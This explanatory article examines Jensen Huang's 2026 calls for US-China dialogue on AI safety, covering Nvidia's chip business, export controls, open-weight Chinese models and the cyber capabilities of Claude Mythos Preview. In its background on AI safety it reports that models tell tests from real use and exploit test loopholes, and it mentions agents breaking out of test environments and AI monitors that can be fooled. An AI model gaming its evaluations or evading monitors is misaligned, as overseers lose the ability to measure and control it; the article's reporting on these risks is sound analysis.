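# Jensen Huang's October 2026 call for US-China cooperation on AI safety

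## Nvidia, China and the AI safety debate before October 2026

On 14 October 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chipmaker Nvidia, said at a press briefing in London that companies such as Nvidia should work with Chinese AI developers on safety, and that the United States should talk more with China. On 12 November, Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned.

### Nvidia's place in the AI supply chain

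Nvidia designs accelerators, the specialised chips that developers use to build and run AI models. The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI* (2026) describes the company as the dominant supplier. The chips developed from graphics cards, which draw a scene by repeating one small calculation for millions of points at once. A neural network, the type of program behind today's AI, similarly requires vast numbers of multiplications and additions, most of which can be done at the same time.

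Nvidia owns no chip factories. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes most of its accelerators, using machines from a few specialist firms. Cloud companies and AI laboratories buy the accelerators by the thousand to fill data centres. Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026) lists OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, as Nvidia customers. A rule about where Nvidia may sell therefore affects a large share of the world's AI developers.

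They need so many chips because training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations. A model consists of parameters, numbers that training adjusts repeatedly to improve the model's predictions of the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A single chip running at a peak rate of 10¹⁵ operations a second would take some 190 years. Ten thousand such chips would take about a week, though real machines take longer because they run well below their peak rate.

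Running the finished model takes less computation per token, about two operations per parameter, but continues for as long as the model is in use. If users ask the same model for a billion answers a day, each a thousand tokens long, about 2,300 of those chips must run around the clock. If the model first writes ten thousand tokens of intermediate reasoning for each answer, the number of chips needed rises more than tenfold.

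This processing power is usually called compute. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain, found that using more compute in initial training continues to improve models. It also found that a growing part of recent progress comes from later techniques, such as letting a model use more compute while it works out an answer. Developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on data centres, betting that these gains will continue. The bet matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time.

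Huang, an engineer born in Taiwan, co-founded Nvidia in 1993 and had run it for 33 years by 2026. In July 2026 he told an interviewer that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense", according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026). The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for stricter regulation, and some in the industry asked for a slowdown (a deliberate, shared slowing of frontier AI development). Huang became the best-known voice on the other side. When he appealed in London for cooperation on safety, he thought most of the fear was overblown, and his company had chips to sell in China.

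### What AI safety covers

AI safety is work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. The harm can happen in three ways, and people who say "safety" are often thinking of only one.

Misuse means that a person uses a working AI system to do harm. Bengio and colleagues document that criminals already use AI for scams, fraud and blackmail, though nobody has good figures on how often. A more serious worry is that AI could help people make weapons. In 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop a biological weapon.

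In a malfunction, the system gets something wrong without anyone intending harm. In early 2026, leading models could answer expert questions in mathematics and science but still fail to recover from a basic error partway through a long task. Such a failure does little harm in a chat window, but it does more when the model is an agent, a system that acts on its own through software, and has access to a company's files.

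Loss of control is the most disputed of the three. It means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control, with no clear way for people to regain it. Bengio and colleagues class it as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability, and put systemic risks such as effects on employment in a separate category. This section names loss of control separately because the dispute between Huang and the AI laboratories is largely about whether to take it seriously. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda from July of that year, also has a separate heading for assessing loss-of-control risk.

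Testing is a weak point for all three. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A developer could then release a model with a dangerous ability that no test had revealed. Bengio and colleagues also describe a dilemma for governments, because regulating too early may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Much of the 2026 argument over AI safety is about which of these mistakes is worse.

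The three concerns give two rival countries different reasons to talk. Each can do a lot about misuse and malfunction at home through its own laws and tests. Loss of control is harder to contain within a border. A system that escaped its operators in one country could do harm in the other, so each government has some interest in the other's laboratories being careful, even if it doesn't trust them.

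### Export controls

Export controls are US rules that restrict the sale abroad of certain technologies, here advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. A company that wants to ship a controlled chip to China needs a licence, which the government may refuse or grant on conditions. In August 2025, the Trump administration licensed some chips from Nvidia and its rival AMD in exchange for 15% of the revenue, according to Fortune (2025). Washington's stated aim, as Newsio (2025) quotes it, is to limit China's ability to make advanced chips and its access to "related computing and AI applications". This aim reflects a fear that Nvidia's products would help the Chinese military. Huang played down that fear in an interview covered by Butts, in *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang brushes off US fears*. Chips are easy to restrict because they are physical goods from very few suppliers, whereas a new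 training method can be sent abroad by email. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, argues that the controls only speed up Beijing's drive to supply itself, chiefly through the electronics company Huawei. Washington has not accepted that view, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported fresh curbs on AI chips in November 2026.

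### Chinese developers and open-weight models

China has several developers near the frontier. The Star's *China’s open source AI is ‘a catalyst for global progress’* (2025) reported that Huang, in a July 2025 speech in China, praised the language models of the start-ups DeepSeek and MiniMax, the e-commerce group Alibaba, the search company Baidu, and Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat. A year later another start-up, Moonshot AI, drew most of the attention in Washington with its model Kimi K3. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang argues American companies should be allowed to use Chinese AI* ranked Kimi K3 behind Anthropic's Fable 5, then the best American model, but level with the somewhat older GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, at a third of their cost.

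Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters. Huang and most journalists say "open source", but strictly that term would also require the developer to publish the training code and data. The best-known American models are closed. Their developers keep the parameters on their own servers and let customers send in requests. According to Fortune (2026), a closed model is easier for a business to use because the developer runs and maintains it, while an open one gives the business more freedom to inspect and adapt it.

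Outside researchers can examine the internals of an open-weight model for flaws, which they can rarely do with a closed one. But the developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor how people use it, stop them from training its safeguards away, or recall it once a fault is found. An American company that runs a Chinese open-weight model must also either rely on the Chinese developer's safety work or redo it, which gives the two countries' AI industries a practical matter to discuss.

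Models with open weights still need chips to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. That is far more than the memory of a single accelerator, so anyone who downloads the model needs many accelerators to run it at a useful speed.

In the summer of 2026, Washington was debating whether to restrict such models over security risks and the alleged theft of intellectual property. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the laboratories lobbying to keep them out. Huang disagreed with these two large customers and said that American companies should "absolutely" be free to use the models.

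### Three kinds of cooperation

"Working with China on AI safety" can mean at least three things, and they differ in who has the power to bring them about.

Companies can cooperate with one another without a treaty. They might swap methods for testing models, share tools for monitoring agents, or warn one another when a safeguard fails. But they would have to reveal things they would rather keep from competitors, and American firms would have to stay within the export controls.

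Chinese and American scientists were discussing AI risks directly well before Huang called for more such dialogue. The senior advisers to the survey by Bengio and colleagues include Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. China also nominated a member of the advisory panel that reviewed the survey. The United States is not on the published list of nominating countries, but American scientists still took part, which suggests that research contacts can go further than official ones. Such exchanges can produce a shared account of the risks, but they cannot bind companies or governments.

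In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on formal talks, called the AI dialogue, and on an incident channel through which each can tell the other about serious AI incidents. China's official account, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes both. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) explains that the American name for the talks is the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because the White House prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

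凤凰网's *黄仁勋：英伟达在AI安全上“绝对必须”与中国公司合作* (2026), which draws on the American broadcaster CNBC, reports that in London Huang spoke of Nvidia working with Chinese AI companies, mentioned conversations with many researchers in China, and urged the United States to talk more. Huang could act on the first two without asking anybody, but could only try to persuade the United States to do the third.

### Timeline, April to November 2026

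- **April:** Huang makes an earlier version of the argument for US-China dialogue on a podcast.
- **21 July:** Huang defends Chinese open-weight models in an interview with Axios.
- **August:** Huang says AI laboratories should pace themselves if they feel out of control, as Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, recounts.
- **September:** Huang tells the broadcaster CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 is zero, Dina reports.
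- **23–25 September:** Chinese President Xi Jinping visits the United States, and the two governments agree on the AI dialogue and the incident channel.
- **14 October:** Huang calls for cooperation with China on AI safety in London, a date that 新浪财经's *黄仁勋称绝对必须与中国AI合作* (2026) confirms.
- **12 November:** Huang resigns from Nvidia, and the finance chief, Colette Kress, becomes interim chief executive.
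- **15 November:** EconoTimes' *Former Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says U.S.-China Dialogue Matters for AI Safety* (2026) reports on an interview from October in which Huang repeats the call.
- **19 November:** US President Donald Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen, in southern China, as Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, reports.
- **20 November:** US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the two presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

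## What Huang said in London on 14 October 2026

Huang stopped in London on Wednesday 14 October, during a European tour ahead of an Nvidia event in Berlin. He met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke at an event in Mayfair, gave Bloomberg an interview and answered questions at an evening media briefing. He made his appeal for cooperation with China at the briefing. CNBC reported it on 15 October, and several Chinese-language outlets retold CNBC's story within a day.

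### The words "absolutely must"

Huang called AI powerful and potentially dangerous, according to 新浪财经. In all the Chinese-language accounts, he said Nvidia "absolutely must" work with Chinese AI companies to monitor the technology's risks. The accounts put only "absolutely must" in quotation marks, and the rest of the sentence appears to be CNBC's summary. Those two words made the headlines, and Guancha, a Shanghai news site whose article the portal 凤凰网 republished, prints them in English.

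The full sentence that the outlets quote as Huang's own is weaker. In it, he says that "we" should cooperate with each other so that the technology advances safely. He does not explain who "we" are, and a listener could have understood Nvidia and the Chinese companies, the whole AI industry, or the two countries. This matters because Nvidia is mainly a supplier. The American companies with the most to tell Chinese developers about failed safeguards are laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and Huang cannot commit them to anything.

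A reporter asked how Nvidia planned to work with the Chinese companies. Huang answered that it would of course be through dialogue, and added that he already talked with many researchers in China. He mentioned researchers rather than the companies the reporter had asked about, though some of those researchers may well work for AI companies. He did not name any or describe what they discuss.

The remarks ask different things of different people:

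| Huang's remark | Who would have to act | How the accounts give it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia must work with Chinese AI companies on the risks | Nvidia | Summary with two quoted words |
| "We" should cooperate so that AI advances safely | Unclear: Nvidia, the industry or both countries | Full quotation |
| He already talks with many researchers in China | Huang himself | Part quotation |
| The United States should talk more with China | The US government, most naturally | Full quotation |
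| Britain should do the same | The British government, most naturally | Full quotation |
| Britain could bring the parties together | The British government, most naturally | Summary |

Huang's remarks left almost everything about the talks open, as might be expected of a few answers at a press briefing. He did not say which risks the talks should cover, which would determine who needs to take part. Talks on criminal misuse would need police and security staff, while talks on agents that break out of their test environments would need laboratories willing to describe their own accidents. He did not propose a forum or, in any of the accounts, mention the official AI dialogue that Washington and Beijing had agreed to three weeks earlier. He also did not promise that Nvidia would share tools or test results with anyone in China.

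He also left out verification, the means for each side to check what the other tells it. How much this matters depends on what the talks are for. If a Chinese laboratory publishes a flaw in a safety test, an American one can repeat the test. A promise to hold back a dangerous model is much harder to check, because the other side cannot see inside the data centre. The dialogue Huang described could start without verification, but it could not by itself support an agreement on limits.

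Huang had made a similar appeal on a podcast in April, which Analytics Insight covers in *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Urges Direct US-China AI Talks*. In September he told the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein that AI safety requires the two countries to cooperate because unsafe AI on either side would hurt everyone, according to the summary by 冷眸 (2026) in *黄仁勋最新访谈*. This argument is stronger than any in the accounts of the London briefing.

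### Britain as a go-between

Huang told the briefing that Britain's "intellectual capital", its scientists and research, gave it the standing to convene international conversations about AI. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang warns UK against relying on 'opaque' AI models* (Ingham, 2026) quotes him going a little further and calling the country "phenomenally well-positioned" to mediate between the United States and China. As a mediator, Britain would have to help the two countries settle disagreements, and both would have to trust it to do so.

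Britain had convened such a meeting before, at the 2023 summit, which both the United States and China attended. trend.at's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK* (2026) describes the country as a leader in checking AI models for safety risks and its AI Security Institute, a government body, as highly regarded. But Britain has no major AI developer of its own, as The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) points out, so it has little to trade in a negotiation. It is also a close American ally, which might make Beijing wary of it as a mediator, and Washington and Beijing had just agreed to talk directly. Technical meetings on how to test models seem a more realistic British contribution.

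### $250 million in computing time

Huang's only concrete offer on safety that day was to British researchers. Nvidia promised $50 million worth of compute a year for five years, for research on the safety and security of AI agents. 第一财经's *英伟达投入2.5亿美元推进英国智能体安全研究* (2026), citing Nvidia's website, reported the news shortly after 2 p.m. in China (7 a.m. in London). The Straits Times names the University of Oxford and University College London among the participating institutions. Carrillo (2026), in *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK*, adds Imperial College London.

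Cloud companies in Britain that work with Nvidia will supply the researchers with time on advanced computers. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) stresses that the pledge consists of computing capacity and includes no grant payments. The amount of capacity depends on the price. At $2.50 per accelerator-hour, for example, $50 million would buy 20 million hours, enough to run about 2,300 accelerators continuously for a year.

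Universities can use that much compute because testing an agent means running it many times. Suppose an agent does something dangerous in one run out of a thousand. A laboratory that runs it a hundred times has only about a 10% chance of seeing even one failure, and it needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance. Each run may involve hours of work by the agent, often with a second model monitoring it, and the laboratory has to start again whenever it changes a safeguard. Few universities can pay for this themselves. They will still have to find money for staff elsewhere, since compute can't be used for salaries.

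Huang presented the pledge as part of a general principle that AI's capabilities and its safety have to improve together. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, welcomed the pledge and said it would help make future AI safe and useful to humanity, trend.at reports. The same article traces the months of public argument about AI's dangers to a series of cyberattacks by AI agents, which explains why the money is for agents in particular. All the universities named are British, and Huang made no comparable offer when he called for work with Chinese companies.

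### Cutting off an unsafe customer

In the Bloomberg interview, which The Straits Times carried, Emily Chang asked Huang whether he would stop supplying an irresponsible developer. "It's a hypothetical, but yes," he replied. But he said Nvidia would talk to the customer first, and that "there's a limit to the judgment we apply" to how other companies use its general-purpose technology.

Nvidia can learn little from its chips about whether software is safe, because an accelerator does the same multiplications whether it is running a dangerous agent or a weather forecast. The company would have to rely on the developer's own account, outside tests or leaked information, and Huang did not say which would be enough. He also thinks that AI can be controlled and that the present level of concern is unwarranted, so he would presumably want strong evidence before acting.

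A halt in supply would also work slowly, because the chips already in data centres would keep running. Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, so Nvidia would need those companies to cooperate. The threat has even less force against Chinese developers, because export controls already keep Nvidia's most advanced chips from them.

Nvidia can turn buyers away. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he would cut off customers*, reports that the company drew up a list of approved buyers in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan in 2025, and that more than half of its earlier customers in the region lost their clearance. Vetting a buyer is easier than judging a buyer's research, though. In the Klein interview, Huang had put the duty on the laboratories, saying, according to 冷眸's summary, that a laboratory unable to control its own AI must shut down. Under his London answer, a supplier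 might also act if the laboratory does not.

Huang's preferred remedy is more technology. He told Bloomberg that the industry should speed up work on containment, which keeps an AI system within set limits, and on monitoring. "AI is that monitor," he said. In practice, one model would read what another does and raise an alarm or block an action. This approach is attractive because agents are too fast and too numerous for people to watch each one, but the monitor is itself an AI model and can miss things or be fooled.

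Dina notes that Nvidia is building a team to check agents before businesses use them, and that wider use of agents increases its chip sales. Developers do need good monitors, whoever sells them. But Huang moved from monitors to a much broader conclusion, "So we should accelerate AI technology," which does not follow, because a company can speed up work on monitors without also speeding up the models they monitor.

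Bloomberg also reported that Huang described the fears about AI as "growing pains" among young companies and complained that the industry does a "horrible job" of explaining its benefits. These remarks are in slight tension with the briefing, where he treated the risks as serious enough to require work with a rival country's companies. They are consistent if he means ordinary engineering risks, which a company can find and fix, and not the prospect of AI ending humanity, which he has repeatedly dismissed.

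### Advice to use open models

Huang also warned British companies and public bodies against relying on closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic for their most important work. Ingham quotes him as saying "You simply cannot afford to outsource that" about tasks where an organisation needs to see inside the system for reasons of trust, regulation or national control. Huang said a closed service was "fine, frankly" for less important work, and that users need both open and closed models.

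This is partly a safety argument. A hospital or ministry that runs an open model on its own computers keeps its data in-house and doesn't have to worry that a supplier will change or withdraw the model. The large laboratories reply that open models lack the guardrails of their own products. Both claims can be true because they concern different risks.

Nvidia has a commercial interest in this advice. In September it agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models, for $12.93 billion. Ingham notes that OpenAI and Google are designing chips that could reduce their need for Nvidia's. If thousands of organisations ran their own models, Nvidia would depend less on a few very large customers.

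A British ministry that followed this advice might choose a Chinese model. It would then have to decide, as American users do, how far to trust the developer's safety work. Huang did not raise this point in the reported remarks.

### How the outlets told it

The Chinese-language headlines are all about cooperation but give different amounts of context. 凤凰网's own headline includes Nvidia, Chinese companies and AI safety. Guancha's leaves out Nvidia and safety, so it reads as a general duty to work with Chinese AI companies, and 新浪财经's is broader still. Sputnik's *黄仁勋：英伟达必须与中国AI公司合作* (2026), from the Chinese service of the Russian state news agency, keeps Nvidia but omits safety. A reader who saw only the last three could easily have thought Huang was proposing a business partnership.

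The articles themselves restore the safety context. 凤凰网 and Guancha also mention Huang's disagreement with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic over regulation. 新浪财经 leaves this out, so its readers would not have learned that Huang was on the sceptical side of an argument about safety in the US. Sputnik mentions the researchers who want a slowdown but not Huang's disagreement with their employers. It also omits his idea of Britain as a convener, which the two longer Chinese articles include.

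Most English-language coverage of the visit led with subjects other than US-China cooperation. Bloomberg's story in The Straits Times is about the threat to cut off unsafe customers and does not mention China. Dina wrote about the same threat. Ingham, writing for a British business magazine, leads with open models and includes one sentence on mediation between the United States and China.

Reporters' selection of what to cover shaped what people heard. Chinese coverage presented Huang as the American chief executive who wanted to work with China, while much of the English coverage presented him as one who might refuse to sell chips. The difference was not simply that Chinese outlets promoted the appeal and Western ones ignored it. The Chinese articles would not exist without a report by CNBC, an American outlet, and the reporters were covering different occasions, with different questions.

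### The second October interview

On 9 November Bloomberg released footage of an interview in which Huang argued at greater length, and in English, for talking to China. *Jensen Huang’s defense of China under scrutiny after alleged spy affair* (Carbonaro, 2026) identifies it as an October conversation with Emily Chang for *The Circuit*, Bloomberg's interview programme. Chang also did the London interview, so both may come from a single sitting, but neither article makes that link.

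EconoTimes reported on 15 November that Huang had called China a rival rather than an enemy in an October interview. It does not name the programme, but the interview is very probably the one on *The Circuit*, because the content matches closely, including his remarks on the number of Chinese AI researchers and on China's wish for prosperity. The article describes Huang as Nvidia's former chief executive, which was correct on that day. ChinaTechNews' *Donald Trump Claims Credit for Jensen Huang Returning as Nvidia CEO* (2026) reports that he was back in the job by 24 November.

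In the footage, Huang told Chang that China has more AI researchers than any other country and that many of them work at the laboratories. He said Americans compete with China, but "they're not our enemies." Both countries want to be successful and rich, he said, and he thought Americans should respect that wish in the Chinese and even take comfort from it. He concluded that anyone who cares about the safety of the world must "open dialogues" and work with the Chinese "in every possible way".

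The first step is sound. If a large share of the people who understand these systems are Chinese, a discussion of the risks that excludes them will miss much of what is known. The appeal to shared prosperity is less convincing, because two countries can both want prosperity and still distrust each other's militaries. "In every possible way" also goes well beyond the dialogue he had described at the briefing. Taken literally, it would include trade, and in the same interview he called the American restrictions on chip sales to China a mistake that is "hard to unwind". Someone could support the dialogue and still oppose those sales. According to EconoTimes, he did not specify what might change his mind about the sales.

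Huang kept business and safety further apart in another interview that month, with Fortune. *What Nvidia's CEO told Fortune about China* (Nusca, 2026) quotes him calling the Chinese market "large and growing" and saying he thought Nvidia could serve it well. The quoted answers are about business and do not mention safety.

Before the *Circuit* footage appeared, The New York Times had reported that US officials believed a woman with whom Huang had had an affair was a Chinese intelligence asset, which gave viewers more reason to notice what he said about China. China's foreign ministry called the reporting "unsubstantiated" and a smear. Huang had recorded the interview before the allegations became public, and his view of dialogue had been on record since April. Carbonaro's article nonetheless presented his words as a defence of China that had come under scrutiny. A month earlier, they would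 have passed as another chief executive's opinion on trade and technology.

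## Huang's earlier call, on a podcast in April 2026

Six months before the London briefing, Huang argued at much greater length for talking to Chinese researchers, in an interview with a host who objected at almost every turn. The Dwarkesh Podcast, an American interview programme on technology, released the conversation on 15 April 2026. About 37 minutes of it are about China, according to the transcript that the host, Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Jensen Huang*. Patel told Huang he did not know whether selling chips to China was a good idea and that he liked to argue against his guests. He had put the opposite case to Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who supports export controls.

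*Nvidia’s Huang says Mythos shows need for US-China AI dialogue*, a Bloomberg report in The Star, leads with Huang's wish for dialogue. Huang brought this up during the interview's discussion of chip sales, as part of his answer when Patel asked whether advanced chips in Chinese hands would threaten American security.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Patel was asking about Claude Mythos Preview, a new general-purpose AI model that was unusually good at hacking. Anthropic had announced it on 7 April and given it only to selected organisations, which were to use it to find and repair flaws in important software under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's stated reason was that such abilities would soon spread, possibly to people who were not committed to using them safely.

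A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use, and an exploit is the code that does so. The most valuable flaws are zero-days, which the program's maintainers do not know about and so have not patched. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that the model found zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and would have let an attacker crash machines remotely. Anthropic's researchers found it during a thousand runs that cost less than $20,000 in total.

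The bigger change was in writing exploits. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a set of flaws in the Firefox browser. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned these flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that it solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could do before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. But the simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized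 for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say how it would do against a well-protected target. A month later, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version had completed the same attack in six of ten attempts, and a second simulation in three.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called Project Glasswing a "fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June 2026 review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, took a middle position. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit writing, and put the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen. It found the gain in discovering flaws much harder to judge. Companies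 recorded a much larger number of serious flaws that spring, but Anthropic had given them up to $100 million in credits to search with, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. On curl, a heavily checked piece of networking software, Mythos Preview produced five reports, only one of which was a real vulnerability, and a minor one.

### Huang's argument, step by step

Patel asked Huang to imagine that Chinese companies and the Chinese government had the chips to train a model like Mythos and run millions of copies of it. Huang's reply comes down to four steps:

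1. China will have capable AI whatever the United States does. It has chips, plenty of energy and, by his count, half the world's AI researchers. He said Mythos Preview had needed only a "fairly mundane" amount of compute, which China also has.
2. Treating China only as an adversary closes off contact between researchers. Huang called this contact "glaringly missing".
3. Researchers on both sides need to talk, and the two countries should "try to both agree on what not to use the AI for".
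4. A research dialogue is therefore "probably the safest thing to do", while the United States still tries to win.

In the same answer, Huang called China "an adversary" and said he wanted America to have the most compute and to have it first. But he objected to "victimizing" China and making an enemy of it.

He was also less alarmed by Mythos than Patel was. He said AI is supposed to find bugs, and he was delighted that it had become so good at it. He expected that thousands of other agents would one day monitor each capable AI agent to keep it safe. Developers would need open models to build those monitors, and many open models come from China, which gave him a second reason not to cut Chinese researchers off. His argument was an early version of the case for AI monitors that he made to Bloomberg in October.

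### Does a lead in compute buy time?

Patel's main objection was about timing. He cited estimates that China could produce about a tenth of the computing power the United States has, because export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of the country. Chinese factories were still making 7-nanometre chips, an older generation. Patel said China could eventually train a model like Mythos, but an American company had got there first and could hold the model back for a month while others patched their software. He argued that more chips for China would shorten that head start.

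"We should always be first and we should always have more," Huang answered. But he thought Patel's argument worked only in an extreme case: "They have to have no compute." In his view, China had already passed the amount of compute that mattered. It could make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, since it had energy to spare, and its researchers could close some of the remaining gap with better algorithms.

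Huang was thinking of the minimum compute needed to build one dangerous model, while Patel was thinking of what each additional chip adds, since more chips help to train a model sooner or run more copies of it. Patel said that a million AI hackers are much more dangerous than a thousand.

Huang's measure suits training a model, and Patel's suits running it afterwards. Suppose an American laboratory trains a model with 3% of its country's compute. A country with a tenth as much compute could train the same model in the same time by using 30% of its own, which would be painful but possible. But if both countries then devoted the same share of their compute to running the model, the United States could run ten times as many copies.

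The number of copies matters more for some attacks than for others. At the price Anthropic paid for its OpenBSD search, an attacker could search a thousand programs for under $20 million, a small sum for a government. Breaking into thousands of networks at once would take far more compute. For the first kind of attack, the main obstacle is getting hold of the model, so the time China needs to build one matters most.

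Huang did not estimate this. He called China's compute "enormous", but later said the United States had a hundred times as much as anywhere else, which would put China ten times further behind than Patel had claimed.

Tests in the months after the interview gave a partial answer. AISI found that two Chinese open-weight models matched the hacking ability of American models released four or five months earlier, but warned that this did not show whether such models would match the recent jump by Mythos Preview. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, a hundred days after Anthropic's announcement. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined it together in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One benchmark tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in a browser component. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%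 and never reached the final stage, in which a model runs code of its own choosing, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. Leading American models scored 76.2% and reached that stage on 20 of the flaws.

Patel was right that the Americans had a lead, at least over the Chinese models that outsiders could test, and it lasted longer than the month he mentioned. Huang's claim that China had enough compute may still be true, because a country can have enough compute to build a model without having built it.

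Some defenders were better able to use the time than others. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Large companies could act quickly because they were repairing their own code. Mozilla, for instance, fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. Repairs to open-source software, which volunteers often maintain and much of the internet depends on, went far more slowly. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly because they could not keep up.

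Anthropic keeps a public count of the open-source flaws. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied out the May figures for a security mailing list, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November:

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
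| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of patched flaws doubled, but the backlog tripled. Anthropic also had almost 38,000 candidate flaws by November, and outside security firms had reviewed only about a sixth of them.

These numbers probably make the danger look greater than it is. Anthropic sent many of the reports without checking them first, so some are false alarms. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the severity ratings that Claude and the maintainers gave the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. Garrity, whose employer sells data on vulnerabilities, also found 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's detailed ledger when its dashboard showed 421. Even so, nobody in this dispute thinks maintainers have fixed most of the flaws Mythos found.

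A lead therefore gives defenders some time, but not nearly enough to repair everything. This weakens Patel's hope that they could patch their software before China caught up. It also gives Huang a better argument than the one he made. If repairs take years and a lead lasts months, there will be a period when both countries have such models and much of the world's software is still open to attack. The two countries would have good reason to be talking by then, however many chips China has.

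### Which steps carry the conclusion

Huang spent most of the half-hour arguing that China will have capable AI and that American policy hardly affects when China gets it or how much it can run. The case for dialogue requires only the weaker claim that China will get capable AI at some point, which almost everybody accepts, including Patel.

Huang exaggerated when he said contact was missing. Chinese and American scientists were already working together on surveys of AI risk, and he later said he had such contacts himself. His claim is easier to defend if he meant the people who build the most capable models, whose employers have reasons to keep them quiet.

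The weakest step in Huang's argument is the one from talking to agreeing on forbidden uses. Researchers can agree that nobody should use AI to attack hospitals or power grids, but they don't control the intelligence services that might do it. Governments could promise not to, but hacking is hard to trace, so a government that broke its promise could deny it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, called Huang's answer on Mythos "especially poor" because it came down to asking the Chinese not to use AI for bad purposes.

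Open-weight models make an agreement on uses even harder. *Kimi K3’s Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026) reported, four days before the model could be downloaded, that AISI and CAISI had found its safeguards did not block offensive hacking. A Chinese laboratory could keep a promise about its own conduct and still give criminals everywhere a hacking tool by releasing a model's weights. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes AISI's warning that open models with growing hacking skills create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The two sides would have to discuss what to test before releasing a model's weights and which abilities should stop a release. Huang, who wants more open models, did not discuss this.

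A more modest dialogue would avoid some of these problems. Chinese and American companies run much of the same open-source software, so a patch for a flaw in it protects both countries. Laboratories could compare methods for testing hacking ability, or agree on how to warn maintainers without overwhelming them. Neither step would require anyone to trust a promise about secret operations. But attackers could also use a report of an unpatched flaw, so the two sides would probably have to begin with methods and with flaws that maintainers had already fixed.

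Huang concluded that dialogue is the "safest" course, but he compared it only with turning China into an enemy. He did not consider a third policy, in which the United States talks to China while restricting China's access to chips.

### Accepting the dialogue and rejecting the chip sales

That policy is coherent. Someone who thinks export controls delay Chinese models by a year can still want a dialogue, because the delay is temporary. To justify selling chips as well, Huang had to assume that the extra compute would add little to what China can already do, and that the United States would lose more by leaving the Chinese market than it would gain from a longer lead.

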